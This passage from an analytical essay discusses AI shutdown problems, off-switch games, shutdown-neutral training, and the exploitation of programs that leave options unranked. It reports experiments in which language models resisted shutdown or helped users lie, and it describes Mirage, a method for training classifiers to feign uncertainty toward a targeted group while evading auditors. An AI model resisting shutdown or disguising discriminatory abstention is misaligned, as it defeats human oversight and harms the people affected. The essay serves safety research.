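- **Pluralistic non-convergence:** powerful agents with uncertain objectives will not do this unless the others probably threaten a wide range of objectives.

Eckersley proves neither. He supports them mainly with a political analogy, arguing that totalitarian movements have often been based on claims of moral certainty.

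Totalitarian convergence depends on what the machine is certain about. A machine certain that it should maximise people's control over their own lives would defeat its objective by disempowering them. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) argues similarly that self-preservation may help with one of an agent's goals but conflict with others, such as respect for human preferences. Eckersley allows for such cases in a footnote that excludes objectives finely tuned to preserve all other agents, though he doubts anyone could define one. With that exclusion, the conjecture is as much about the content of objectives as about certainty.

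Pluralistic non-convergence has a more serious problem, because some resources are useful for every candidate objective. For example, a program might give welfare a weight anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6 and fairness the rest. It scores 5 on both with its present budget, and would score 8 on both if it diverted a neighbouring hospital's budget. Diverting the money is three points better at every weight, so the program ranks it first despite its uncertainty. The neighbouring hospital poses no threat but has something useful. Eckersley's exception could be stretched to cover anyone who competes for money or computing power, but it would then cover nearly everyone, and the conjecture would guarantee very little.

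Uncertainty can give a machine a reason to acquire resources. Eckersley lists research to break the tie among the things a very capable machine might do when undecided, and research takes money and computers. Thorstad discusses a theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar that suggests uncertainty could also give a machine a reason to avoid being shut down. The theorem concerns reward functions under which shutting down is best. If the reward for being shut down is swapped with the reward for some state that the machine can keep returning to, shutting down is no longer best, provided the machine gives enough weight to the future. The more such states there are, the more of these swapped functions favour staying on. A machine that spread its credence evenly over all of these functions would therefore usually expect to do better by staying on.

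Thorstad rejects the assumption that training is equally likely to produce any reward function that fits the training data, because current models generalise from what they have learned. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking (2026)* adds that we learn little about how an agent will behave from knowing what most rearrangements of its values would lead to. These are good objections to a prediction about trained systems, but they don't help a designer who deliberately spreads a machine's credence over a very wide range of objectives and expects this to restrain it.

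### The off-switch game

Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analysed a more specific benefit of uncertainty in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016). A robot is considering an action on someone's behalf but doesn't know whether she would want it. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let her allow the action or switch the robot off. Its only aim is to serve her interests, so it treats her use of the switch as evidence that the action would have been bad.

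Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and switching off is worth 0. Acting is worth 6 − 4 = 2 on average. A perfect judge would allow the action only when it was good, so deferring to her is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. If she errs at rate e, she blocks some good actions and allows some bad ones, and deferring is worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e.

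At an error rate of 15%, deferring is worth 4.5. At 40%, deferring and acting are both worth 2, and above 40% the robot does better by acting.

If the robot gives the action a probability p of being good, where p is at least one half, acting is worth 20p − 10 and deferring is worth 10p − 10e. The robot should therefore defer when the judge's probability of error, e, is lower than its own, 1 − p. This is the rule for referrals that carry a penalty, with the penalty set to zero.

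The rule also shows how overconfidence weakens deference. If the robot believes that p is 0.9, it will not consult a judge who errs 15% of the time. If p is really 0.6, the robot gives up an option worth 4.5 for one worth 2. An off switch matters most when a machine is wrong about what people want, but the machine has the least reason to leave the switch alone if it is also confident.

In this game, the person has complete preferences and the robot ranks its three moves by expected value. The benefit comes from the robot's uncertainty about those preferences, so the game doesn't show that incomparability would have the same effect.

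### Why deference requires uncertainty

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game (2017)* extended the game to arbitrary beliefs and human irrationality. Benavoli and colleagues object that it treats an irrational person as someone who minimises her own utility. In their own version, from December 2025, she is boundedly rational: she nearly always picks the better option when the difference is large, but chooses almost at random when it is small. The robot learns her utilities from her past choices and then proposes an option to replace the status quo. The value of deferring depends on both sides:

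| | The robot is certain of her utilities | The robot is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| **She is rational** | Deferring is as good as the best alternative | Deferring is always optimal |
| **She is boundedly rational** | Deferring is never optimal | It depends on the size of her errors and the robot's uncertainty |

A robot that is certain what its options are worth does worse on average by deferring to a person who sometimes chooses wrongly. Suppose the robot knows that its proposal is worth 10 and the status quo 8, and that the person would pick the proposal 90% of the time. Deferring is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 8 = 9.8, while acting on the proposal is worth 10. The same holds for any two unequal values and any chance of error, because a weighted average of two different numbers is always below the larger one.

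A rational person will pick whichever option is better, while an uncertain robot can only pick the one that looks better on average. Her choice is worth at least as much in expectation. A robot will therefore defer to a fallible person only if it is explicitly uncertain, but uncertainty does not guarantee that it will defer.

Benavoli and colleagues tested this with 1,000 simulated people, each of whom supplied 30 noisy preferences. A robot that kept only its best estimate of the person's utilities never deferred, whereas robots that also represented their uncertainty sometimes did. If asking is penalised at all, a robot that is certain of the person's utilities never defers, even to a rational person. Benavoli and colleagues therefore advise people who want to keep supervising a robot not to penalise communication with it. This advice conflicts with methods that teach programs to defer by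 penalising each referral.

These results assume a robot that maximises the person's expected utility and has no other reason to obey her. In their earlier paper, *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), Benavoli and colleagues interpret any failure to defer as disabling the off switch. That is a strong interpretation, because a program can issue a refund without asking and still leave its off switch working. They also acknowledge there that real people and machines are unlikely to share the same starting beliefs, although the proofs assume they do.

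### Forced answers look like mistakes

Benavoli and colleagues prove that when a rational person cannot rank two options because she is torn between two values, a machine trained on choices she was forced to make will model her as error-prone.

In their model, a person who has to choose combines her two utilities with a weight that varies a little from one occasion to the next. Let t be its average and τ its standard deviation, and let d₁ and d₂ be the first option's leads on the two utilities. She picks the first option with a probability of approximately

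Φ([t d₁ + (1 − t) d₂] / [τ |d₁ − d₂|]),

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a value. Ordinary random error produces a formula of the same form, so the machine can mistake her shifting weights for errors. The apparent errors are largest when the two values pull in opposite directions.

For example, kidney policy A scores 8 on welfare and 2 on fairness, and policy C scores 4.5 on both, so A leads by 3.5 on welfare and trails by 2.5 on fairness. If the weight averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the formula gives a probability of Φ(0.5/0.6), or about 80%, that she picks A. A machine that assumes a single utility with equal weights scores A at 5 and C at 4.5. It wrongly treats the 20% of her answers that favor C as mistakes, even though both policies are acceptable to her. If it is certain of its scores, it values letting her decide at 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 4.5 = 4.9,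 which is less than 5, so it adopts A without asking.

To fix this, Benavoli and colleagues let people answer that two options are incomparable. The machine learns a separate utility for each value and compares options on all of them. Suppose C is the current policy and the machine proposes A. Acting scores 8 on one value and 2 on the other. In their model, a person keeps the status quo unless the proposal is better, so if the machine defers, she keeps C, which scores 4.5 on both. Neither result beats the other on both values, so the machine no longer has a reason to bypass her. They prove that no other move dominates deferring to a rational person, whether or not the machine is certain of her utilities.

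This removes a reason against deferring without giving the machine a reason to defer. Nothing dominates acting either, so a machine that may take any undominated option could still adopt A. Benavoli and colleagues add a rule that the undecided robot takes no action, and this rule stops it from imposing the policy.

### Will the machine expect to learn anything?

"Off-Switching Not Guaranteed" (2025), by the philosopher Sven Neth, gives two reasons why an uncertain machine might not defer. The machine might not value learning what people want, and even if it does, it might not be certain of learning their actual preferences. Raising e in the off-switch game can represent unreliable answers. A machine that does not value learning is a deeper problem, because the argument for deferring assumes a particular way of valuing information.

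A robot that cannot put a precise number on e may not defer either. Suppose the action still has a 60% chance of being good, by the robot's estimate, but the robot knows only that the judge's error rate is between 5% and 50%. Deferring is then worth between 1 and 5.5, and acting is worth 2, so the robot cannot rank the two. If it chooses the option with the better worst case, it acts. With a precise estimate of 20%, it would have deferred, so the imprecision makes it less deferential in this case.

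Benavoli and colleagues reply to a similar criticism that a machine can use precise probabilities to learn imprecise preferences. This answers a concern about how to model the person's values, but it doesn't give the robot a precise estimate of her reliability. A hospital with few records of its committee's mistakes may not be able to provide that estimate.

Even a rational person can be a poor judge if the machine has information she lacks. In an example from *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), a user wants to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs operating system version 1.0 or 2.0, and only her AI assistant has the information about which version the deletion code was written for. If her computer runs version 1.0, code for that version would gain her 3 points, but code for version 2.0 would crash the computer and lose her 5.

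If she has version 1.0, her best response to a request for permission is to switch the assistant off. An assistant with version 1.0 code therefore does better by running it without asking, because asking would lose those 3 points. If it could tell her which code it had, it would no longer have this reason not to ask. For the same reason, a hospital program that refers a case should send the committee the facts behind the referral.

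### Thornley's gap between shorter and longer runs

In the off-switch game, a machine defers because it expects the person's decision to be useful. Thornley wants machines to accept shutdown without relying on that expectation. As Thorstad explains, Thornley first proved that, under six assumptions, an agent will try to prevent its shutdown button from being pressed if it prefers what will happen if the button stays unpressed, and will try to get the button pressed if it has the opposite preference. One assumption is that the agent cares only about what happens afterward, not about whether it tampered with the button. An agent that cares enough about results to be useful will often have one of these preferences.

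Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes training agents to have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. A trajectory is an agent's full sequence of actions and their results, and its length here is the time until shutdown. Such an agent might prefer collecting three coins in a day to two in a day, but have no preference between three coins in a day and ten in a week.

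The agent must leave two coins in a day and ten in a week unranked, rather than rank them as equal. If it ranked both two and three coins in a day as equal to ten in a week, it would also have to rank two and three coins in a day as equal to each other, and it would have no reason to do its job well.

Thornley proves that POST, together with other conditions, leads an agent to disregard how likely each length is and consider only how well it would do at each one. Suppose a short run yields 2 coins and a long run 10, and each is equally likely. For one coin, the agent can jam the button and make the long run 90% likely. An agent that maximises expected coins will pay, because 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.2 is more than 6. For Thornley's agent, jamming the button means 1 coin instead of 2 in a short run and 9 instead of 10 in a long one. It is worse off at either length, so it doesn't pay. (If jamming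 were free, the agent would have no reason for or against it.)

An older proposal, utility indifference, rewards the agent for being shut down so that it values shutdown and continued operation equally. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) considers a simple version, in which this reward equals what the agent expects to receive from the moment it reaches the button. The agent may still prefer a route that avoids the button. For example, if it expects 8 after reaching the button and 9 from a route around it, it still prefers the detour to a shutdown reward of 8.

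Thornley's gap is a design feature and doesn't reflect a judgment about value. People may have excellent reasons to want a surgical robot to finish an operation, but a robot built to his design would still have no preference between finishing and being shut down halfway. If it reported the two outcomes as morally incomparable, the report would be false. Moral incomparability also doesn't make a machine easier to switch off. A program that cannot rank Ana and Ben may still rank staying on above being shut down, because it can promote both welfare and fairness by staying on.

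### Training agents to be neutral

Thornley and colleagues, in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*, first trained simple agents in small grids, where the agents could collect coins and choose between shorter and longer runs. The reward shrinks when an agent keeps choosing runs of the same length. This encourages the agent to vary the length at random, which the researchers call being neutral, and to collect as many coins as it can whatever the length of the run, which they call being useful. The agents learned to do both.

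Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, extended the training to larger neural networks and to two language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In grids reserved for testing, the networks scored 11% or 18% higher on usefulness than conventionally trained ones, depending on the learning algorithm. The researchers then tested the language models on an unfamiliar kind of problem, in which the models could accept a loss to influence when shutdown occurred.

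| | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of influencing shutdown | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Share of prompts where influencing it was the likeliest choice | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.00 |

The first row shows that a model answering at random according to its probabilities would still interfere fairly often, even though the second row looks like near-complete success. Another version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* compares four language models with copies trained on a conventional reward. The share of answers that influenced shutdown was 5 to 20 percentage points lower for the four models than for the copies, and 17 to 27 points lower in a follow-up test where interfering promised little gain. These results on written problems are encouraging, but they do not show what a capable agent would do if it discovered during a long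 task that someone was about to switch it off.

### What does neutrality cost?

Thorstad's main objection is that a neutral agent gives up too much. Suppose the best short run collects 1 coin, and an agent can press a button to get a longer run that collects 100. A conventional agent presses it. A perfectly neutral agent picks each length half the time and averages 50.5 coins, yet it gets the maximum usefulness score, because that measure compares it only with the best possible result at each length. Adding coins to the longer run can make the gap between the two agents as large as one likes. Thorstad notes that Cullen and colleagues know their measure differs from the ordinary idea of usefulness.

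The loss matters more if the agent has to keep itself running than if people decide how long it runs and it only has to work well in the meantime. For example, if a flat battery counts as shutdown, a neutral eldercare robot has no reason to spend time recharging just to run longer.

Thorstad also questions whether the problem is serious enough to justify the drawbacks. He discusses an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that requesting the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to allow shutdown lowered the rate to 2% for o3, 0% for GPT-5 and 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the instruction said that shutdown took priority over everything else. Thorstad points out that this was one task with no serious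 harm at stake, and that Google DeepMind researchers eliminated resistance in three models by explaining more clearly how to comply.

He thinks a request to stop should itself change what an agent does, because the request is evidence that continuing is dangerous and because the agent may care about respecting people's wishes. That is plausible for a machine that cares about people. Thornley's proposal is meant to work even if training fails to produce such a machine, so the disagreement is partly about how likely that failure is.

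Benavoli and colleagues propose a solution to the shutdown problem that does not require leaving shorter and longer runs unranked. They give obeying a shutdown instruction absolute priority, so that no number of other tasks can outweigh it. A fixed bonus for obeying would not be enough, because a bonus of 100 outweighs three tasks worth 30 each but not four. The proposal shows that accepting shutdown does not in principle require unranked actions, though how to build this into a real system remains open.

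### What the machine does next

Suppose the designers of the program that could divert a neighbour's budget add a third candidate objective, which counts taking the money as wrong. Taking it and leaving it alone are now unranked. Whether this protects the neighbour depends on what the program does when it has no ranking. If it leaves things as they are, the neighbour keeps the money. If it tosses a coin, it takes the money half the time, and over ten such opportunities it will almost certainly do so at least once.

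If the program asks a person instead, the neighbour's safety depends on who that person is. The director of the neighbouring hospital would refuse, but the program's own director might welcome the money. An off switch raises the same issue, since an agent that never resists shutdown will also let a thief shut it down. Designers who rely on unranked actions for safety must therefore specify what the machine does in the meantime and whose answer it accepts.

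## Can people exploit a machine that declines to rank?

Anyone who knows what a program does with unranked actions can try to exploit it. They might make it a series of offers that together leave it worse off, even though it has no reason to refuse any one of them. Or they might change the description of a case so that the program can no longer rank the actions.

### Two switches that lose half a point

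A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the person making it, that leaves her with something worse than she could have kept. Suppose the hospital's program can switch between transplant policies and currently uses policy A, which scores 8 on welfare and 2 on fairness. A consultant offers it policy B, which scores 2 and 8, and then policy E, which scores 7.5 and 1.5. Because the program accepts any weight on welfare from 0.4 to 0.6, it cannot rank B against A or E, so it allows either switch. If it makes both, it ends up with E, which is half a point worse than A on both values.

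In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), Johan Gustafsson argues that this kind of vulnerability makes incomplete preferences irrational. He concedes that the two-switch version is a poor way to exploit anyone, because the agent may stop after the first trade. A program that tosses a fair coin whenever it has no ranking would end up with E only a quarter of the time. In another quarter of cases, the consultant would only have exchanged B for A, which may be no use to him.

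Gustafsson therefore constructs a version in which the agent has to pay because it is cautious. In the hospital example, the consultant makes four offers, and the program has the full list in advance. Any fee is subtracted from both of a policy's scores, and accepting any offer ends the series.

1. Keep A for a fee of 0.1.
2. Keep A for a fee of 0.2.
3. Switch to B for nothing.
4. Switch to B for a fee of 0.1.

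A program that refuses all four keeps A for nothing. But Gustafsson's reasoning, which starts from the last offer, leads it to accept the first:

- At offer 4, A is unranked against B with a fee, so the program might choose either.
- At offer 3, refusing could therefore end in B with a fee, which is worse than B for nothing. The other possible result, A, is no better than B. A cautious program accepts.
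- At offer 2, the program is in effect choosing between A with a fee of 0.2 and B for nothing. These are unranked, so it might choose either.
- At offer 1, refusing could end in A with a fee of 0.2, which is worse than A with a fee of 0.1. The other possible result, B, is no better. A cautious program accepts and pays for a policy it already had.

If two options can stay unranked even when a small fee is added to one of them, a long chain of such offers could justify one large payment to make the consultant go away. Gustafsson adds that completeness is a reasonable requirement even for a limited mind. An agent doesn't have to store a ranking of every pair if it has a method for ranking two options when it compares them, just as a calculator can add numbers without storing every sum.

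The argument assumes that a choice should depend only on the options still available. Gustafsson replies that a program that has just turned down B when it was free can still consider paying for it, odd as that might seem, because the earlier refusal is a sunk cost.

### Remembering what it turned down

In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley rejects the claim that agents must maximise expected utility to avoid such losses. An agent with gaps can instead follow a policy of never choosing an option that is worse than one it has already turned down. After leaving A for B, the program would refuse E, which is worse than A.

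The policy also prevents exploitation through the four offers. A program that has refused B when it was free will not pay for B, so at offer 4 it keeps A. One that has refused to pay 0.1 for A will not pay 0.2. Refusing the first offer can now lead only to A or B without a fee, so by the same cautious reasoning the program refuses. Seamus Bradley, in *Pick the sugar*, also argues that an agent can have incomplete preferences and still choose rationally over time, using the example of a choice between a scuba-diving holiday and a safari.

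The drawback is that the program's choices depend on its history. A program that switched from A to B refuses E, while one that started with B may accept it, although both face the same two options. Gustafsson would call this a mistake. A hospital that only wants to avoid losing half a point can accept it, since the program needs only a list of refused options. But if the program starts each session with an empty list, the consultant can offer B today and E tomorrow. If the list identifies policies by name, he might get past it by renaming one.

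An agent that avoids losses can still miss gains. John Wentworth, who writes about AI alignment, suggested that an agent with gaps should trade only for something it strictly prefers. A program that follows this rule never loses, but if it starts with E and could switch to B and then to A, it stays with E. In *Why Not Subagents*, Wentworth and David Lorell later argued that agents with gaps will tend to commit themselves to a complete set of preferences to stop missing such gains.

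Thornley answers that an agent can look ahead and see that it can get A. Wentworth objects that real agents seldom know which trades are coming. Thornley replies that the agent can treat the future as a gamble. If there is a 50% chance that someone will later offer A, and the agent would accept with probability p, then switching to B gives it a 0.5p chance of A and otherwise leaves it with B. The agent can compare that gamble with E. It may still be unlucky, but it won't have knowingly passed up a sure gain.

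He also shows that commitment does not always help. For example, a short-sighted agent might have to choose between two unranked options, X and Y. In half the cases, choosing Y would have led to an offer of an improved X, and in the other half, choosing X would have led to an offer of an improved Y. If the agent chooses X with probability p, it misses an improvement with probability 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p), which is 0.5 whatever p is, so committing to X or to Y makes no difference. If the first situation arises 60% of the time, committing to Y lowers the chance of missing an improvement to 0.4. Wentworth and Lorell's argument therefore depends on which situations the agent expects to face.

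Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* gives general proofs that an agent following a particular rule never knowingly accepts a sure loss or gives up a sure gain, even when chance affects the results. Under this rule, the agent compares whole plans, discards any that is worse than another available plan, and avoids any that is worse than an earlier alternative. The proofs assume an idealised agent that can survey every plan, and Petersen did not test a working system.

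### Does the list of refusals fill in the gaps?

Wentworth suspects that such policies implicitly complete the agent's ranking, because each choice between unranked options adds a new preference. Thornley accepts that this happens to some extent, but thinks the ranking would become complete only after the agent had faced a very wide range of options, which might take a long time or never happen.

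In the hospital example, once the program has left A, it always refuses E, so it behaves as if B were better than E. But it can still return to A, because A is not worse than itself. Policy C, which scores 4.5 on both values, is unranked against A and B. None of the three is worse than another, so refusing one never rules out the others. The program can keep switching among A, B and C in any order, however many switches the consultant offers.

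Petersen proves that this holds generally. If preferences are transitive, options stay open when they are unranked against one another and nothing beats them, even if new options keep appearing. A further result gives a minimum number of options that stay open. It applies when all options can be sorted into groups so that two options are comparable only if they are in the same group. The hospital's policies can't be sorted this way, because policy D, which scores 3 on both values, is comparable with both A and B, but A and B are not comparable with each other.

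Wentworth's remaining objection concerns what the agent does after it has chosen a plan. Petersen describes a mule that cannot compare hay with water and sets off towards the hay. Its path is then predictable, but Petersen sees no harm in that, because the mule could have chosen either. Wentworth replies that behaviour is what matters for the shutdown problem. An agent might arbitrarily pick a plan in which nobody presses its shutdown button, and then act to prevent anyone from pressing it. This is a serious worry about a machine that people may need to interrupt, but it matters less for a program that advises a committee. That program can store its weightings separately from its refusals, and report that B and E are unranked even while its list stops it from switching to E.

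Thornley also concedes that an agent with gaps in its preferences has no obvious reason to keep them. An agent normally resists changes to its preferences because the new ones would lead to choices it now disfavours. Turning a gap into a preference has no such effect, so someone who wants to fill the gaps may meet no resistance.

### Adding a value to remove a ranking

The second way to exploit the program is to introduce a new value, which requires no series of trades. The program ranks A above D because A scores higher at every permitted weight. An official who favours D claims that the program has overlooked a third value, continuity with past practice, on which D scores 10 and A scores 0. He asks only that the program permit any weight v from 0 to 0.3 for this value, with welfare and fairness sharing the rest in the same proportions as before.

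| Weight of the third value | A's score | D's score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.4 to 5.6 | 3.0 |
| 0.1 | 3.96 to 5.04 | 3.7 |
| 0.2 | 3.52 to 4.48 | 4.4 |
| 0.3 | 3.08 to 3.92 | 5.1 |

A is ahead in the first row and D is ahead in the last, so the two policies are now unranked. The official could get the same result with a narrower range, as long as its upper limit is above about 0.12.

This works in only one direction. Suppose a program ranks a above b only if a scores higher at every permitted weighting. Let W be the original set of weightings and W′ a larger set that contains all of W.

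1. Suppose the program ranks a above b when it uses W′.
2. Then a scores higher than b at every weighting in W′.
3. Every weighting in W is also in W′, so a scores higher at every weighting in W.
4. The program therefore already ranked a above b when it used W.

Enlarging the set of weightings cannot create a ranking, and it removes the ranking of a above b whenever a new weighting scores b at least as high as a. Adding a member to Wang's ensemble of reward models has the same effect. The proof assumes that the original weightings stay in the set, which they do here because v can be 0. If the official got the program to give his value a weight of at least 0.21, the original weightings would no longer be in the set and D would rank above A.

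No one can tell from the arithmetic whether the third value is a pretext, because a patients' group that noticed a real omission would change the set of weightings in the same way.

### What someone gains from a missing ranking

People could want a ranking to disappear for several reasons, and a defence against one may do nothing about another.

- The official may simply want to block the verdict. If D is the current policy and the program changes nothing without a ranking, making the pair unranked is all he needs.
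- He may want people to read "unranked" as "permitted". A program that may choose any option that nothing beats could now choose D, if the other policies also score 0 on the new value.
- He may want to flood the reviewers. With those same scores, the program goes from ranking five of the ten pairs of policies to ranking one, A above E. If it refers every unranked pair, referrals rise from five to nine, and overloaded reviewers make more mistakes.
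- The hospital itself may want to turn some patients away without refusing them. It can have its program call their cases "uncertain" and send them into a review that few of them complete.

### Operators who abstain on purpose

The best evidence concerns the last of these aims. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical lender that wants to discriminate against some applicants without openly rejecting them. It labels them "uncertain" and puts them through onerous extra checks until they give up, so regulators see few rejections.

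The researchers built models that behave this way. Their training method, Mirage, leaves most cases alone, but for the targeted group it trains the model to split its confidence almost evenly between the possible answers, with slightly more on the correct one. For loans, where the answer is yes or no, they aimed for 60% confidence in the correct answer. A lender that refers every case below 70% confidence would then refer most of the group, while still privately knowing who was likely to repay.

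The method was tested on one artificial dataset and four real ones. In the table, calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right.

| Task | Targeted group | Share of data | Accuracy on the group, before and after | Overall calibration error, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan repayment | Under 35, credit score below 600, home-improvement loan | 2.2% | 93.6%, 93.7% | 0.009, 0.029 |
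| Income above $50,000 | Married, in professional specialty jobs | 8.4% | 76.3%, 76.3% | 0.011, 0.023 |
| Age from a photograph | White men | 22.9% | 61.7%, 61.8% | 0.067, 0.173 |
| Type of object in an image | Willow trees | 1.0% | 92.0%, 92.2% | 0.066, 0.182 |

An auditor who checked only accuracy would find nothing wrong, but comparing confidence with accuracy would show that the model was right far more often than its confidence implied. Rabanser and colleagues pair that check with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that lets the lender prove the figures came from its real model without revealing the model. The proof takes less than a second per test case for the loan and income models, but more than five minutes for the model that estimates age.

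The check fails if the auditor's test data include too few people from the targeted group. It can also raise a false alarm, since models are often badly calibrated by accident. A lender can make the manipulation harder to detect by reducing the model's confidence by a smaller amount, but the targeted cases are then harder to separate from the rest.

This is direct evidence that an operator can build selective abstention into a classifier. It does not show that any institution has done so, and it extends to moral rankings only by analogy. The audit works because loans have outcomes that an auditor can use to check whether the model was right. Nobody can check in that way whether a program should have ranked Ana above Ben. A program that uses published scores and weightings is easier to audit in another respect, though, because anyone can repeat the calculation and see whether the two patients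 come out unranked.

Outsiders can cause abstentions too. Rabanser and colleagues describe 2023 work by Lorenz and colleagues in which an attacker corrupts a classifier's training data so that many inputs trigger its fallback. This makes the system less useful or creates more work for the people who back it up. The attack is similar to flooding the reviewers, although the work doesn't involve moral values.

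### Vague instructions as cover

A person who wants D may not want to say so. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) provides experimental evidence on this. Participants privately saw ten die rolls and earned one US cent for each point reported, so they could profit by lying. In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or instructed a machine to do it. A second study let 801 people choose whether to delegate, and gave similar results.

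| How people reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | about 95% |
| Told the machine what to report for each roll | about 75% |
| Chose example data to train the machine | about 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

The less precisely people had to spell out the lie, the more of them asked for one. Köbis and colleagues attribute this to the moral discomfort of seeing oneself as dishonest, which is weaker when the machine fills in the details. They cite *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (2007), in which Dana, Weber and Kuang used experiments to argue that people's apparent preference for fairness is partly illusory. "Wiggle room" is anything in a situation that lets people act selfishly without having to think of themselves as selfish.

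An "unranked" output could provide wiggle room. An official who adopts D after the program has ranked A first must overrule it, but if the program reports no ranking, he can tell himself and others that the choice was open. This is an analogy, because no machine in these experiments reported that two options were unranked, and the participants were cheating for a few cents in a task with a correct answer.

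The wording of a question also affects whether language models report a gap. In the preference puzzles that Hosseini and colleagues gave to models, adding the words "if known" to a question made some models, depending on the task, more likely to report that no answer followed. However, the puzzles had no moral content, and nobody was trying to manipulate the models. The closest results for moral verdicts come from Cheung, Maier and Lieder, whose rewordings changed which answer the models gave but did not make them withhold one.

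### Defences

A program can check firm prohibitions before it ranks anything. If D breaks one, the program removes D from the list, and adding value to D cannot restore it. Benavoli and colleagues suggest a related order of priority for language models, in which a developer's instructions always outrank a user's.

Experiments with language models suggest that a written instruction may not be enough. Köbis and colleagues also had people write instructions in ordinary language for human and machine agents. When the instructions asked for complete dishonesty, the human agents complied about 25% to 40% of the time. Four language models, all since superseded, complied about 95% of the time in the die-roll task and 60% in a similar task about declaring income for tax. A general reminder about fairness helped less than an explicit ban on misreporting. The ban worked best when the researchers added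 it to the user's message, where it cut the odds of compliance by more than 99% in the die-roll task and by about 94% in the tax task. Köbis and colleagues find this discouraging, because somebody has to write such a ban for each task. Benavoli and colleagues mention a similar pattern in Jeremy Schlatter's shutdown experiments, where most models resisted shutdown more when permission to shut them down came from the developer's instructions than from the user's message. A separate program that removes forbidden options before the model sees them would not depend on where the instruction goes.

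Prohibitions protect only against actions that somebody thought to forbid. People can also exploit the prohibitions themselves, since an official who gets A classified as forbidden no longer needs a third value.

Treating "unranked" as distinct from "permitted" stops people from using the lack of a ranking as permission. The program would adopt D only if a rule or person had explicitly approved it. This does not stop an official who wants to block a verdict, and may even help him, because requiring approval for every change favours the existing policy. A hospital could instead have the program fall back on the earlier ranking. If a new value makes A and D unranked, the program keeps A ahead of D until the committee has considered that value.

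That works best alongside limits on who may add values, and when. The hospital can accept proposals from anyone but apply them only to future cases, so that nobody can invent a value to win a pending case. Before the committee decides, the program can list every ranking that the proposed value would remove. In the example, it would show that an upper limit of 0.1 on the new weight leaves A above D, while a limit of 0.3 does not. The committee would then have to justify the higher limit. However, a closed committee could keep out real objections. If the hospital ignored the patients' group, it would protect its ranking from criticism as well as from manipulation.

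Testing reworded versions of a case helps when a language model supplies the scores. If D scores 10 for continuity in one description and 2 in another that states the same facts, someone should check the score before the program uses it. The tester has to make sure the versions state the same facts, since new information should be able to change the result. The program should also report unstable answers separately from conflicts between values. If it required every version to agree, anyone could create a gap by supplying one misleading description.

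Referral audits are the main protection against abuse by operators, but an overall referral rate can hide a change in how one group is treated. If a lender that normally refers 5% of applicants in every group starts referring everyone in a group that makes up 2% of applicants, the overall rate rises only to 6.9%. An auditor must break the figures down by the right combination of characteristics, and has to think of that combination first. In the loan experiment, it was age, credit score and type of loan. A high rate can be justified if a group's cases really are harder, so the auditor should also record how long referred applicants wait and how many eventually get a loan.

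### Gaming a complete ranking

A program that ranks everything is no harder to manipulate than one that declines to rank, but it is manipulated differently. Suppose A and B both score 5 when welfare and fairness have equal weights. Raising the weight on welfare from 0.5 to 0.51 puts A ahead, 5.06 to 4.94. If the program instead allows any welfare weight from 0.4 to 0.6, moving either limit by 0.01 leaves A and B unranked. Someone who wants A to rank above B must raise the lower limit past 0.5.

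If the program uses equal weights for welfare and fairness and a single weight for continuity, the third value, D overtakes A once continuity's weight passes about 0.17. With the range, an upper limit above 0.12 on continuity's weight is enough to remove the ranking, but reversing it takes a lower limit above 0.21. A partial order therefore makes a ranking easier to remove but harder to reverse. Which of these matters more depends on what the hospital does when the program gives no ranking.

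Complete rankings have other weak points. Adding a theory with extreme stakes can decide the result, as with the firefighting robot, and so can adding an irrelevant option, as with Ecoffet and Lehman's trolley agents. In the experiments by Köbis and colleagues, the dial that led to the most dishonesty set a trade-off between accuracy and profit, which is the kind of weight a complete ranking needs.

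A complete and transitive ranking avoids Gustafsson's money pump. Completeness alone is not enough, as his example of sugar in coffee shows. Someone may taste no difference between one lump and two, or between two and three, and still prefer three to one. Because her indifference persists through small changes, a variation of the same pump works against her. A program that treats any two scores within half a point as tied has the same flaw.

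If someone manipulates the program into wrongly ranking Ana ahead of Ben, he can at least appeal the ruling and ask the hospital to defend the weight it gave to waiting time. But if the program keeps referring his case to the committee, he has nothing to appeal. He then needs to know which values conflicted in the program's analysis and who added them, and he needs a deadline for the committee's answer.
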